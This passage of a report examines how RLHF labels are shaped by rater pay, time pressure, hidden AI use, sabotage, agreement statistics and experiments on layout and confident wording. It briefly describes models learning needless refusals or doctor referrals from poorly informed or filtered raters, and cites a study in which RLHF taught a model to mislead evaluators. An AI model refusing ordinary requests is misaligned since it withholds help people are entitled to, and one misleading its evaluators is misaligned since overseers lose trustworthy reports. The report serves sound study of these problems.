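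Many workers see an "average estimated time" when they open a task, and more than half of these workers felt that the estimates were often too short for accurate work. The effect on their labels depends on how the employer pays. Suppose a firm pays $15 an hour, but only for the estimated time, and allows five minutes for the headphone refund, so the task pays $1.25. A rater who opens the shop's policy and checks the order date takes eight minutes and earns about $9.40 an hour. Another skims both replies in three minutes, earns $25 an hour, and is more likely to prefer the friendly promise of a refund. Most of the survey's respondents were employees with an hourly wage, so for them the estimate is more like a target that they might get into trouble for missing. Both arrangements reward speed, and the easiest way to save time is to skip the checks that nobody sees.

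Google's raters describe similar pressure. In September 2025 the Guardian published an investigation of GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that had contracted thousands of US raters to work on Google's AI. The raters earned between $16 and $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which reports on the investigation. One rater told the Guardian she felt pressure to work faster even on sensitive medical subjects. In 2023 Bloomberg had interviewed workers at Appen and Accenture who reviewed replies from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarises their accounts of pay as low as $14 an hour and work "at breakneck speeds".

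The survey is more reliable on some questions than on others. People with grievances are more likely to fill in a union's questionnaire, so its figures on dissatisfaction are probably too high for US data workers in general. A random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, but that calculation doesn't apply when respondents choose themselves. Answers about wages depend less on mood, and the Guardian's range for GlobalLogic is close to the survey's figures, although both may have reached some of the same people. The survey report also contains small errors. It says 86 percent worry about meeting their financial responsibilities, but the 63 percent who worry often and the 26 percent who worry sometimes add up to 89. These problems don't undermine the basic finding that unpaid waiting and tight time estimates exist at large suppliers, but the percentages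 can't be taken to describe the whole workforce.

### Tasks beyond a rater's training

Eighty-seven percent of respondents, the highest figure in the survey, said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. That is about 139 people if everyone answered the question.

The work of the rater who spoke to the Guardian covered chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined someone newly diagnosed sitting in a car and "googling what I'm editing". She could care about that person and work conscientiously without knowing whether a dose was right.

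Raters who can't judge the substance of a medical reply may prefer the one that sounds more confident, has a neater layout or looks safest, for example because it tells the patient to ask a doctor. A reviewer would find it much harder to fault that last choice than the endorsement of a specific but wrong dose. Enough of these labels could teach a medical agent to send people to a doctor even when it could have answered well. This would look like caution, but it might come from the raters' ignorance of medicine rather than anyone's view about risk. None of these reports measured how often raters choose this way.

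One remedy is to hire people who know the subject. beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* quotes a Business Insider report on Project Stagecraft, which the data company Handshake AI runs for OpenAI. Freelancers from fields such as animal husbandry, music composition and commercial flying create materials meant to teach ChatGPT about their occupations. One contractor said the pay was $50 an hour or more. Business Insider reviewed dozens of pages of project documents, including step-by-step instructions.

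| Workers | Reported hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Raters of Google's Bard, 2023 | From $14 | Popular Science |
| US data workers employed part-time, 2025 | Median $14.60 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| US data workers on independent contracts, 2025 | Median $20.50 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| US data workers employed full-time, 2025 | Median $21 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Google's raters at GlobalLogic, 2025 | $16 to $21 | Futurism |
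| Specialists on Project Stagecraft | At least $50 | beSpacific |

The better-paid specialists also do different work from the raters. A rater picks from replies that a model has already written, so the result can be no better than the best of them, while a pilot who writes material about flying can add things that no model reply contained. If other projects divide the work this way, specialists have more influence over what a model treats as competent work in their trade, and lower-paid raters have more influence over its tone and manners. One project is weak evidence for that, and step-by-step instructions also limit what the specialists can contribute.

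### Keeping the work

Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter who lives between London and Los Angeles, took up AI training when television work dried up. *I Work in Hollywood* (Fowler, 2026), published by WIRED and the Economic Hardship Reporting Project, describes her 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months. In the print version, *Hollywood Ending* (Fowler, 2026), she says she is known as "ri611" on one platform. She judges whether a chatbot's tone is natural or flat, affected or annoying. She also looks for patterns in pictures of furniture and removes strangers from group photographs. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2026), she says that between February and April 2026 she was "hired and fired on seven different projects" across four platforms. An AI system interviewed her, and recent graduates managed her. Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI training, replied that it tries to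 give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

*As Hollywood jobs dry up, workers are quietly training AI models* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes editors and executives doing the same kind of work, with unstable pay and much disorganisation. Fowler's account is still that of one person, a professional writer who disliked the job. It is useful because she counted her contracts and covered several platforms over most of a year. Longreads notes that the money can be good, which is more consistent with the insecurity Fowler describes than with uniformly low pay.

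Job insecurity gives a sensible rater reason to agree with the reviewer on an open question, even when the rater thinks the reviewer is mistaken. A permanent employee can argue and wait for the next case, but on a project that may close within two weeks, arguing takes unpaid time and could lose the rater the next contract. Agreeing was also the safer choice for the annotators in the fieldwork who learned what their checkers would accept.

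On a scale like Project Lily's, contractors can also agree with reviewers by choosing safe scores. Suppose a reviewer compares a contractor's scores with their own, and the contractor thinks the reviewer might give a reply anything from 2 to 6. A score of 4 would be at most two points off, while an honest 6 could be four points off. Contractors who want to avoid trouble would therefore score near the middle. The reward model would then get weaker evidence of the difference between good and poor replies, especially for replies that people disagree about.

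Workers could also respond collectively, and the survey is itself part of a union organising effort. Its report recommends that AI companies and their contractors let data workers organise and bargain without fear of breaking non-disclosure agreements. The structure of the industry makes organising hard. Some of the people who rate for Google through GlobalLogic are employed by GlobalLogic itself and others by one of at least seven staffing firms under it, and their rights to paid leave differ. The median respondent had been with their current employer for only a year, and 23 percent called themselves independent contractors, who lack basic protections such as a minimum wage and overtime pay. Many still wanted to stay if conditions improved. A third reported a disability, and several interviewees valued being able to work from home at hours they chose.

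If raters were better organised, they might also produce better labels. Some raters told the interviewers they were frustrated that they couldn't give the detailed feedback that could improve the tool. A union could press for a comment box or a realistic time estimate as well as higher wages.

### Hidden AI use and deliberate bad answers

Eight days after the Project Lily story, 404 Media reported that contractors were losing their jobs for letting AI do the rating. Cox (2026) obtained further internal documents and interviewed three contractors on various OpenAI projects for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Such projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to one document. All three contractors said that reviewers may not use AI in their work, and two said that people had lost their jobs for using it. One contractor admitted to using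 AI, saying "I just needed a little boost," and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of the work.

One document sets out how reviewers should catch raters who use AI. They should look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously quick work, and "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They must not use detection software such as GPTZero, which the document calls unreliable, and may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They must not tell the rater what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide. In Slack channels, reviewers post examples and ask each other whether a text is AI, and a contractor said the answer is usually yes.

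Keeping the detection method secret protects it, but leaves an honest worker accused of using AI with no way to answer the charge. Even careful reviewers could accuse many innocent people. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 contractors use AI, and that reviewers catch 80 percent of them while wrongly suspecting 5 percent of the rest. They would correctly identify 400 contractors and wrongly suspect 475. The real rates are unknown, and asking colleagues doesn't help, because they don't know who wrote the text either.

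The rule may also reward skill at hiding AI use. A contractor who pastes in a chatbot's critique within a minute, long dashes included, is much easier to catch than one who waits ten minutes and rewords it. After a round of dismissals, the remaining AI use will tend to be better hidden. Tight deadlines increase the temptation to use a chatbot, but finishing too fast also attracts suspicion, so contractors may have to hide how quickly they work.

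A developer who openly uses AI feedback chooses the model and the principles it follows, and can test the results. When a contractor secretly asks a chatbot which reply is best, the developer pays for a human opinion but gets the output of an unknown model. If that model is ChatGPT, it is partly grading itself, and any bias toward its own style would enter its training data labelled as human preference.

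Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said that it hires experts for their judgment, that its contracts forbid them to use language models, and that it removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. The only indication of how common the practice is comes from one contractor, who said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Cox's articles invite people who review prompts to get in touch, which attracts people with something to report.

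A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, reported sometimes choosing replies at random without paying attention, and sometimes deliberately picking the worst one to sabotage the training. Random choices add noise, while picking the worst reply produces a label opposite to the rater's real judgment. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating. Whether that is right depends on how many others do the same and how the developer uses the labels.

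This claim comes from one anonymous contractor, and check items give some reason to doubt the extent of the sabotage. Someone who picks at random between two replies has a one in 32 chance of getting five check items right, and someone who always picks the worse reply would fail all five. To keep getting work, a saboteur would need to meet few check items, recognise them or sabotage only occasionally, and the contractor's word "sometimes" fits the last of these. Employers can see a strike and negotiate, but they cannot see this kind of protest because it looks like an ordinary preference in the data.

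### Whether Google's ratings reach its models

A Google spokesperson told the Guardian that "quality raters" give outside feedback on its products, and that their ratings help to measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, incentives that make GlobalLogic's raters hurry might distort Google's measurements without changing its models.

For some of the work this is quite plausible. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google's search results for Telus, told the union's researchers that Google runs the same search through two versions of its algorithm, and raters judge the two pages of results side by side. Google can use their ratings to choose a version without training anything on them.

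Ratings can still affect what users see if they help Google choose which version of a chatbot to release. Suppose one version gives short, correct answers and another gives longer ones that look thorough. Raters with too little time to check facts may favour the longer answers, and Google may then release that version. The raters' working conditions would have influenced how the chatbot answers users, even though no rating had changed the model's weights. The word "directly" does not rule this out. It also does not rule out Google using ratings to tune an automatic grader whose scores then train the model.

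The term "quality raters" may also be too narrow. The woman who worked on chemotherapy answers said she was editing them, and developers use corrected answers for supervised fine-tuning, though that doesn't prove Google used hers this way. Ghost Workers in the AI Machine describes data workers supplying feedback for both RLHF and fine-tuning, but it describes the industry in general, not any particular queue at Google.

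The workers can't settle whether their ratings train the model, because the screen looks the same either way. A person who rates replies all day will naturally believe that the ratings are used for training. Google could settle the question by saying, for each type of task, whether the results go into a training set, a grader or a quality report.

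## Audits of label data: agreement, consistency and fatigue

Workers' accounts suggest that raters rush or guess some labels, but don't show how many. Researchers can look for signs of this in finished datasets if several people judged the same item or one person judged it twice. Laboratories rarely publish such data, so most audits use datasets that academics paid for. The audits measure how well labels match, but researchers need other evidence to tell whether the labels are right.

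### Agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same answer. It can be high simply because one answer is very common. Suppose two raters each check the same 100 replies from the shop's support agent.

| | Second rater: acceptable | Second rater: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: acceptable | 75 | 10 |
| First rater: unacceptable | 10 | 5 |

They agree on 80 replies. But each rater accepts 85 percent of the replies, so two people labelling at random at that rate would both accept 72.25 percent and both reject 2.25 percent. They would agree 74.5 percent of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

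kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. It is low because the raters seldom agreed on which replies to reject. Of the 25 replies that at least one rater rejected, both rejected only five. That should worry a company that relies on these raters to catch false refund promises.

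Other versions of kappa define chance differently. Justus Randolph's 2005 version treats every label as equally likely, so chance agreement with two labels is 50 percent and the kappa for the same 100 replies is 0.60. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which formula produced it.

The best-known agreement figures for RLHF date from 2022 and are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, while Anthropic reported about 63 percent agreement between its researchers and its crowd workers. If raters choosing between two replies would agree 50 percent of the time by chance, those figures correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.26.

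High agreement can also hide a shared bias. Ten raters who can't see the shop's refund policy may all prefer the reply that promises a refund, and ten who accept the same suggestion from a chatbot will agree even if none of them has read the conversation. Shared bias can also raise agreement scores in live customer support.

### When raters disagree with themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reanalysed two public datasets to examine whether raters agree with themselves. In the first, PRISM, 1,500 participants from 75 countries scored chatbot replies, according to *Hidden Consensus* (2026). For the second, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, paid 100 people in the United States to rate 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful and accurate answer would be.

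Ghafouri's team proposes four tests of consistency. A researcher can show a rater the same item again later, reword it, change the order of the items, or compare the rater's answers to related items. The team used the repetition test on PRISM and the rewording test on PluriHarms.

Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where one person had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by hand into four kinds of response.

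| Kind of response | Cases | Example, with one person's scores | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Opinion built on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
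| Genuine preference, still unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The first category comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. The second category covers replies that a person can reasonably see in more than one way. A rater might see the neutral answer about West as balanced one day and evasive another, and score it accordingly.

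These counts don't show how common each kind is, because the team sorted only inconsistent cases. The team judged that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so all 18 cases of small talk fell into the first category almost by definition. The paper also notes that PRISM's scores are overall ratings of turns in full conversations. A rater who gave "Hi there!" a 10 could have been annoyed at something else.

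For PluriHarms, the team found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

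The average scores for these pairs help separate random error from systematic bias. One pair was about reverse-engineering an app for security research. About 22 percent of raters scored its two versions more than 30 points apart, yet the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so the differences mostly cancelled out. On the reactor pair, 24 percent of raters had gaps that large, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Raters found one wording about 15 points more harmful on average, and hiring more raters would not remove that difference. Calling it bias assumes that the two reactor requests are equivalent, which a single researcher decided.

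### Careless raters or hard questions

Ghafouri and colleagues say inattention explains some of the inconsistency but can't explain all of it, because raters who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. The third equivalent pair, about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs, gives their view some support. Only 5 percent of raters gave widely different scores on that pair, and the same people were more than four times as likely to do so on the reactor and security pairs. If carelessness were the only cause, the rates should be closer. But someone skimming an obviously harmless question will probably still score it near zero, so the 5 percent may understate carelessness.

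The replies that repeated the prompt point to carelessness instead. One received a score of 91, which suggests that the rater didn't read it, since anyone who did would see that it was useless. Both explanations are probably right for different items, and they need different remedies. Check items and more time may reduce carelessness, but a careful rater can still be unsure whether a reply is "balanced" or "evasive".

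The paper reports as its main result that removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm verdict for 18.6 percent of PluriHarms prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points, but its appendix supports smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half as much. To compare verdicts, the team simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels of consistent raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. The 18.6 percent figure fits only if these two counts are added, giving 28 of 150 prompts. Keeping only the consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, or about 11 percent.

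In this part of the paper, "inconsistent" also has a different meaning. The team grouped prompts into themes such as privacy, then compared how much a rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. Suppose one rater gives every privacy prompt 80 and every fraud prompt 20. This rater counts as perfectly consistent because the scores never vary within a theme. Another rater gives mild prompts 20 and severe ones 80, whatever the theme. These scores vary as much within themes as across them, which the team treats as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Yet only the second rater is responding to severity, which Li and colleagues deliberately varied when they wrote the prompts.

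The raters who counted as consistent were also stricter, and some of them may have been judging by topic. A developer who screened raters with this measure would probably get a model that refuses more requests, including mild questions on sensitive subjects. The developer might see the screening as quality control and never notice that it had changed what the model treats as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

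### Noise to remove or information about values

Li and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the PluriHarms ratings, treating disagreement as a sign that people hold different values. To test whether a model could learn each person's pattern, they showed GPT-4.1 one person's scores on 100 prompts and had it predict that person's scores on the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when they showed it the group's average scores instead. If most ratings were arbitrary, a person's other scores would not improve the predictions this much.

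Some of the improvement may come from how people use the scale. A rater who never goes above 60 is easier to predict from past scores, whatever that rater's values. Demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2 percent of the variation in scores, or 7 percent once the researchers allowed the traits to interact, while features of the prompts explained 27 percent. Recruiting a demographically balanced group of raters therefore may not capture most of the differences between individuals.

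*Hidden Consensus* argues that disagreement can come from ambiguous wording, different interpretations or different values, and that reducing several acceptable answers to one target loses these differences. Munir and colleagues also object to statistical methods that assume a single true answer and treat raters as imperfect measures of it. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that developers should first establish that a rater's response expresses a preference, since a rater may have no opinion to represent.

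Having raters score the same item twice can settle part of this dispute. If one rater scores a reply 20 both times and another scores it 80 both times, their disagreement is stable and deserves an explanation. If each gives 20 once and 80 once, the scores are little evidence of their values. Even stable disagreement may not reflect different values, because one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Researchers would have to ask the raters what they meant.

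Single labels don't show whether raters disagree with each other or each waver between answers, so a reward model can't recover the difference. Suppose 60 percent of labels prefer a brief refusal to a long apology. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the brief refusal scores log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. The gap is the same whether six raters in ten always prefer brevity or all ten waver and choose it 60 percent of the time. In the first case, the trained agent would adopt a manner that four raters in ten consistently dislike, while in the second hardly anyone would mind.

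Ghafouri's team estimates that repeating 5 percent of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation job. They suggest placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat so that raters don't just remember their answers. Some platforms in the Latin American fieldwork already repeated items, but they penalised workers for changing an answer. That rewards a good memory and makes the test much less useful for identifying workers with settled opinions.

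### Agreement over weeks and shifts

Agreement can also change during a project. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language they all spoke natively. The labels were positive, negative, neutral, mixed and indeterminate. Randolph's kappa fell from 0.92 in the first of seven main batches to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, that means agreement between pairs of students fell from about 94 percent to 68 percent.

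Two of the three students also gave clearly longer runs of identical labels in later batches, which the researchers interpret as a sign of working on autopilot. The average run rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. Tweets in random order with the dataset's final mix of labels would produce runs of about 1.6, so the change is modest. A batch with more neutral tweets, or a student who had begun to favour "neutral", would also lengthen the runs.

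The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students had labelled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The researchers suggest that people working at the same time share a context and similar energy levels. The students may also have been sitting together and talking, even though the software hid their labels from each other. If so, talking partly inflated the early agreement, and the later figures are closer to their independent judgment. Speed didn't explain the decline, since the students sped up most between the first two batches, while agreement was still high, and worked equally fast on tweets they agreed and disagreed about.

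Some later batches coincided with coursework deadlines and exam preparation, so the students may have been tired or busy for reasons unrelated to labelling. The study had only three raters and no correct answers to check their labels against, so it can't establish that fatigue makes raters worse. It does show that agreement can fall steeply between batches even when the overall kappa is respectable, here 0.76. Companies that rate AI agents could easily check for this by calculating agreement for each batch.

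Larger studies give less reason to expect a decline. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million image annotations from Mechanical Turk. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy in describing images fell from 97.9 to 96.6 percent over their time on the job. Accuracy in checking other people's answers rose from 88.1 to 89.0 percent, and the checkers became about 25 percent faster.

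These workers could stop whenever they liked, so those who tired early may have left before reaching 100 tasks. The researchers judged accuracy by the majority vote of other workers, which would miss any drift that everyone shared. About 7 percent of the workers who described images drifted into generic phrases that fit almost any picture, and these still counted as correct. A chatbot rater who writes "clear and appropriately warm" beside every reply could pass a similar check.

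Hata and colleagues also ran an experiment in which some workers needed a score of 96 percent on check items and others only 70 percent. The stricter rule didn't make people more accurate. Of the 267 workers who faced it and could see their score, 200 stopped once they fell below the threshold. Strict checking may therefore affect labels mainly by changing which workers stay. That is fairly harmless when the question has a clear answer, such as whether a zebra has stripes, but on a debatable item it could remove people who hold a minority view.

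Studies of people who make harder judgments have found mixed results on fatigue. In *Social Turing Tests* (2012), paid crowd workers tended to become less accurate at spotting fake social network profiles as they judged more of them, while experts did not. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including one on 605,835 forecasts by financial analysts. The analysts' forecasts were less accurate on days when they issued many, though such days may also have been harder to forecast.

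The most careful test of decision fatigue found no effect. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied nurses who rate the urgency of calls to a Swedish medical advice line. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance because they thought earlier researchers had too much freedom to choose a definition of fatigue that fitted their data. They compared morning-shift and afternoon-shift nurses taking similar calls while the shifts overlapped, and also compared calls before and after breaks. They predicted that tired nurses would fall back on their most common rating or mark more calls as urgent to be safe. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely under no effect as under the predicted effect.

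Nurses have professional training, and a bad decision can injure a patient. A rater on $15 an hour has less training and lower stakes to keep them careful late in a shift, and judging an agent's conversation may mean reading a policy and an order history that a tired person could skip. None of these studies covers that work. A direct test would give the same conversations to some raters early in a shift and to others late. PluriHarms could support a short version now, because each rater saw the 150 prompts in a different random order during a session of about an hour. The test would also need items with known answers, because kappa can't detect strain that pushes all raters towards the same kind of reply.

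## Experiments on raters: time, pay, presentation and AI assistance

Finished datasets, like the Setswana tweets, can show that labels changed but seldom why. In an experiment, researchers can separate the possible causes by giving raters the same items, randomly assigning the raters to different working conditions, and comparing the labels. They seldom use conversations with an AI agent. Most prefer small tasks with known answers, such as finding spelling mistakes, because they can count the errors.

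### Time limits

Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, asked 30 crowd workers in the United States to name the breed of dog in 250 photos. Each photo disappeared after 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, depending on the worker's group. With two similar terriers counted as one breed, the groups were right 88.3, 97.8 and 96.0 percent of the time, respectively. Accuracy was clearly lower at 0.1 seconds, but workers did no better with 2.5 seconds than with 1. With only ten workers per group, the small drop at 2.5 seconds may be due to chance.

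Judging whether a document answers a search query is closer to a rater's job. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, found that time limits improved crowd workers' judgments, measured by agreement with editorial judgments, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds per document. Rahbariasl (2018), in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, allowed 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found no significant difference in quality. Participants did at least as well with a paragraph-long excerpt as with the whole document.

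The participants already had everything they needed on the screen, so these results don't necessarily contradict the data workers who said that tight time estimates made accurate work impossible. For the headphone refund, a rater has to open the shop's policy, find the order date and count the days, and would probably skip those steps under a 30-second limit. Showing the relevant line of the policy next to the two replies, like Rahbariasl's excerpts, might be an easy remedy.

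Lim and colleagues recommend majority votes to correct mistakes workers make in a hurry. When they kept only the dog photos on which three workers largely agreed, accuracy rose to 99.6 percent even with a viewing time of a tenth of a second, but only 161 of the 250 photos qualified. A requester can have workers look at the remaining photos for longer. If agent conversations were filtered the same way, though, the discarded third would contain most of the debatable cases.

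### Pay, bonuses and the risk of rejection

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) reports the most informative experiments on pay. The researchers offered 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article containing 20 planted typos. After accepting the job, some workers learned that they would earn another dollar if they found 75 percent of the typos that others found. Another group got the extra dollar regardless of performance. Both groups found about 1.3 more typos than workers who were offered nothing extra, but the conditional bonus cost less, with total pay of $0.97 per worker instead of $1.50.

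The researchers also told some workers that finding a single typo would guarantee their pay. Among workers with no bonus, those given this guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos on average. The workers without it had apparently been reading more carefully because they feared rejection. Check items create a similar fear, so this is some evidence that check items increase effort. Hata and colleagues found that a stricter pass mark didn't improve accuracy, but the two results are compatible because their experiment compared two levels of threat and had no group that faced no threat.

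Other experiments found no improvement from financial incentives. Ho and colleagues discuss two from before 2015, one by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts and one by Shaw and colleagues. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a later one.

| Experiment | Extra pay | Task | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason and Watts | A higher rate per task | Workers chose how many tasks to do | None, but workers did more tasks |
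| Shaw and colleagues | Bonus of 3 cents on 30 cents | Fourteen incentive schemes compared | Little or none |
| Ho and colleagues, proofreading | Bonus of $1 on 50 cents | One article per worker | 1.3 more typos found out of 20 |
| Ho and colleagues, transcription | Bonus of $1 on 50 cents | Ten short clips of accented speech | None |
| Beck and colleagues | £0.75 on £1.95 for the most accurate tenth | Checking ten figures proposed by an AI | None |

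The size of the bonus explains part of the conflict. In the proofreading task, a five-cent bonus made hardly any difference, while each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more typos found. The type of task explains more. Proofreaders who took an extra minute found 0.42 more typos on average, but in transcription, time and accuracy were unrelated, and a dollar bonus didn't help people who couldn't make out an accent.

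Ho and colleagues think Mason and Watts saw no gain in quality because the instructions in that study had already told workers what would count as acceptable. The two studies also differed in how many tasks each worker could do. Ho's team let each worker do the job only once, so anyone who wanted the extra money had to put more effort into that one article. Mason and Watts let people respond by doing more tasks, as most annotation queues do. One worker quoted in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) said that very high pay makes people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them.

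Better pay could therefore improve a rater's label on a refund case if the rater spends the extra time reading the policy, but it would do much less for a rater who doesn't know the right dose of a chemotherapy drug. How workers qualify for the bonus also matters. Ho's team measured workers against each other, which is harmless when the task involves typos, but the same rule would pay people rating a debatable reply to guess the majority's answer. In the experiment by Shaw and colleagues, the only bonus scheme that clearly changed the results was one that penalised workers for disagreeing with others.

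### Question layout and order

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether screen layout changes workers' answers. They assigned 917 US crowd workers to five layouts, and each group labelled the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. In one layout, both questions appeared together, and a worker could answer both at once by choosing "neither". In others, each question had its own screen, or workers answered one question for up to 50 tweets and then the other question for the same tweets.

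With everything on one screen, workers labelled 26.8 percent of the tweets as hate speech. When they went through the whole batch for hate speech first, they labelled 33.5 percent. The share labelled as offensive language ranged from 51.6 to 59.0 percent and was again lowest with the single screen. The researchers suspect the single screen is the layout most people use, since it takes the fewest clicks.

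The order of the tasks also mattered. Workers who judged offensive language in the first batch found it in 59.0 percent of tweets, compared with 54.4 percent for those who judged it in the second. Kern and colleagues suggest that tired workers may have done the second batch less well. The experiment can't distinguish this from another possible explanation, which is that those workers had just judged the same tweets for hate speech, and some may have felt that a tweet they had already marked didn't need a second mark.

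Labelling tweets is only loosely similar to judging an agent, but the same choice of layout arises in both. A company might list "promises something the policy forbids" among several checkboxes below the agent's replies, or ask about it on a separate screen. On this evidence, raters would probably report fewer such promises with the list of checkboxes, and the company might conclude that its agent was behaving better.

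In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), labels from AI models also shifted with the design of the task, so switching to AI feedback doesn't avoid the problem. Allowing for different runs, task designs and models widened the margin of error to 12.8 percentage points. A developer who only repeats the same prompt would miss much of this variation, because a model can give the same answer every time under one layout and a different answer under another.

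### Expert raters, scoring guides and long replies

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to specialist rating work. They recruited 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge Claude Opus 4.6's work on 30 legal tasks. The model had written versions in response to prompts for excellent, good or intermediate work. The lawyers alternated between two methods, comparing the versions in pairs on one task and, on the next, scoring each version against a list of criteria written by legal experts.

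In paired comparisons, the lawyers preferred the higher-level version 66.9 percent of the time. When they scored the versions instead, the higher-level one came out ahead only 54.2 percent of the time, counting ties as half, even though scoring took a median of 4.7 minutes per judgment and a comparison took 1.9. Versions from different levels earned the same points on about three quarters of the individual criteria. Developers who turn expert judgment into scoring guides risk missing such differences, because a grader model can't reward a difference that the guide leaves out.

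The higher-level versions also tended to be longer. To measure the effect of length, the team regenerated the weaker version in some pairs to make it the longer one, and lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. The researchers estimate that length accounts for about 66 percent of the comparisons' 16.9-point advantage over chance. Without that effect, the lawyers would have picked the better version roughly 56 percent of the time, which is not far above the result for scoring. Yang and colleagues decline to call this bias, since careful legal work often needs more words. That is fair for a legal memo, but a customer asking about headphones rarely needs a longer answer, and a preference for length learned from lawyers could suit that customer badly.

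Comparison beat scoring among both junior and senior lawyers, though its advantage was smallest among the most senior. This is weak evidence of how expertise itself affects labels. Researchers cannot randomly assign years of legal practice as they can a time limit, and people with long careers differ from beginners in many other ways.

### Does confident wording hide errors?

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound cautious in some cases and authoritative in others. Crowd workers then looked for errors, and the researchers checked 300 outputs themselves, about 60 in each style.

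| Style the model was told to use | Factual errors marked by crowd workers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of outputs | 12.5% of outputs |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers ranked the styles in the wrong order, finding the fewest errors in the authoritative texts, where the researchers found the most. The researchers knew what they were testing and their samples were small, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

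The pay rates suggest that the workers missed so much because they worked quickly. They earned £0.60 for checking two texts for seven kinds of error, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. They were supposed to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but a busy worker has less reason to look up a confident sentence than a hesitant one. In the refund case, "Your refund is on its way" sounds as if the writer has already checked.

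More recent work finds the same weakness in people who use models. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that participants relied too much on strongly worded answers in every language tested. They were deciding whether to trust an answer, as a customer would, and were not paid to check it. Factors other than tone can also make errors hard to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), evaluators misjudged 42.9 percent of a model's answers on a question-answering task before RLHF and 58.5 percent afterwards.

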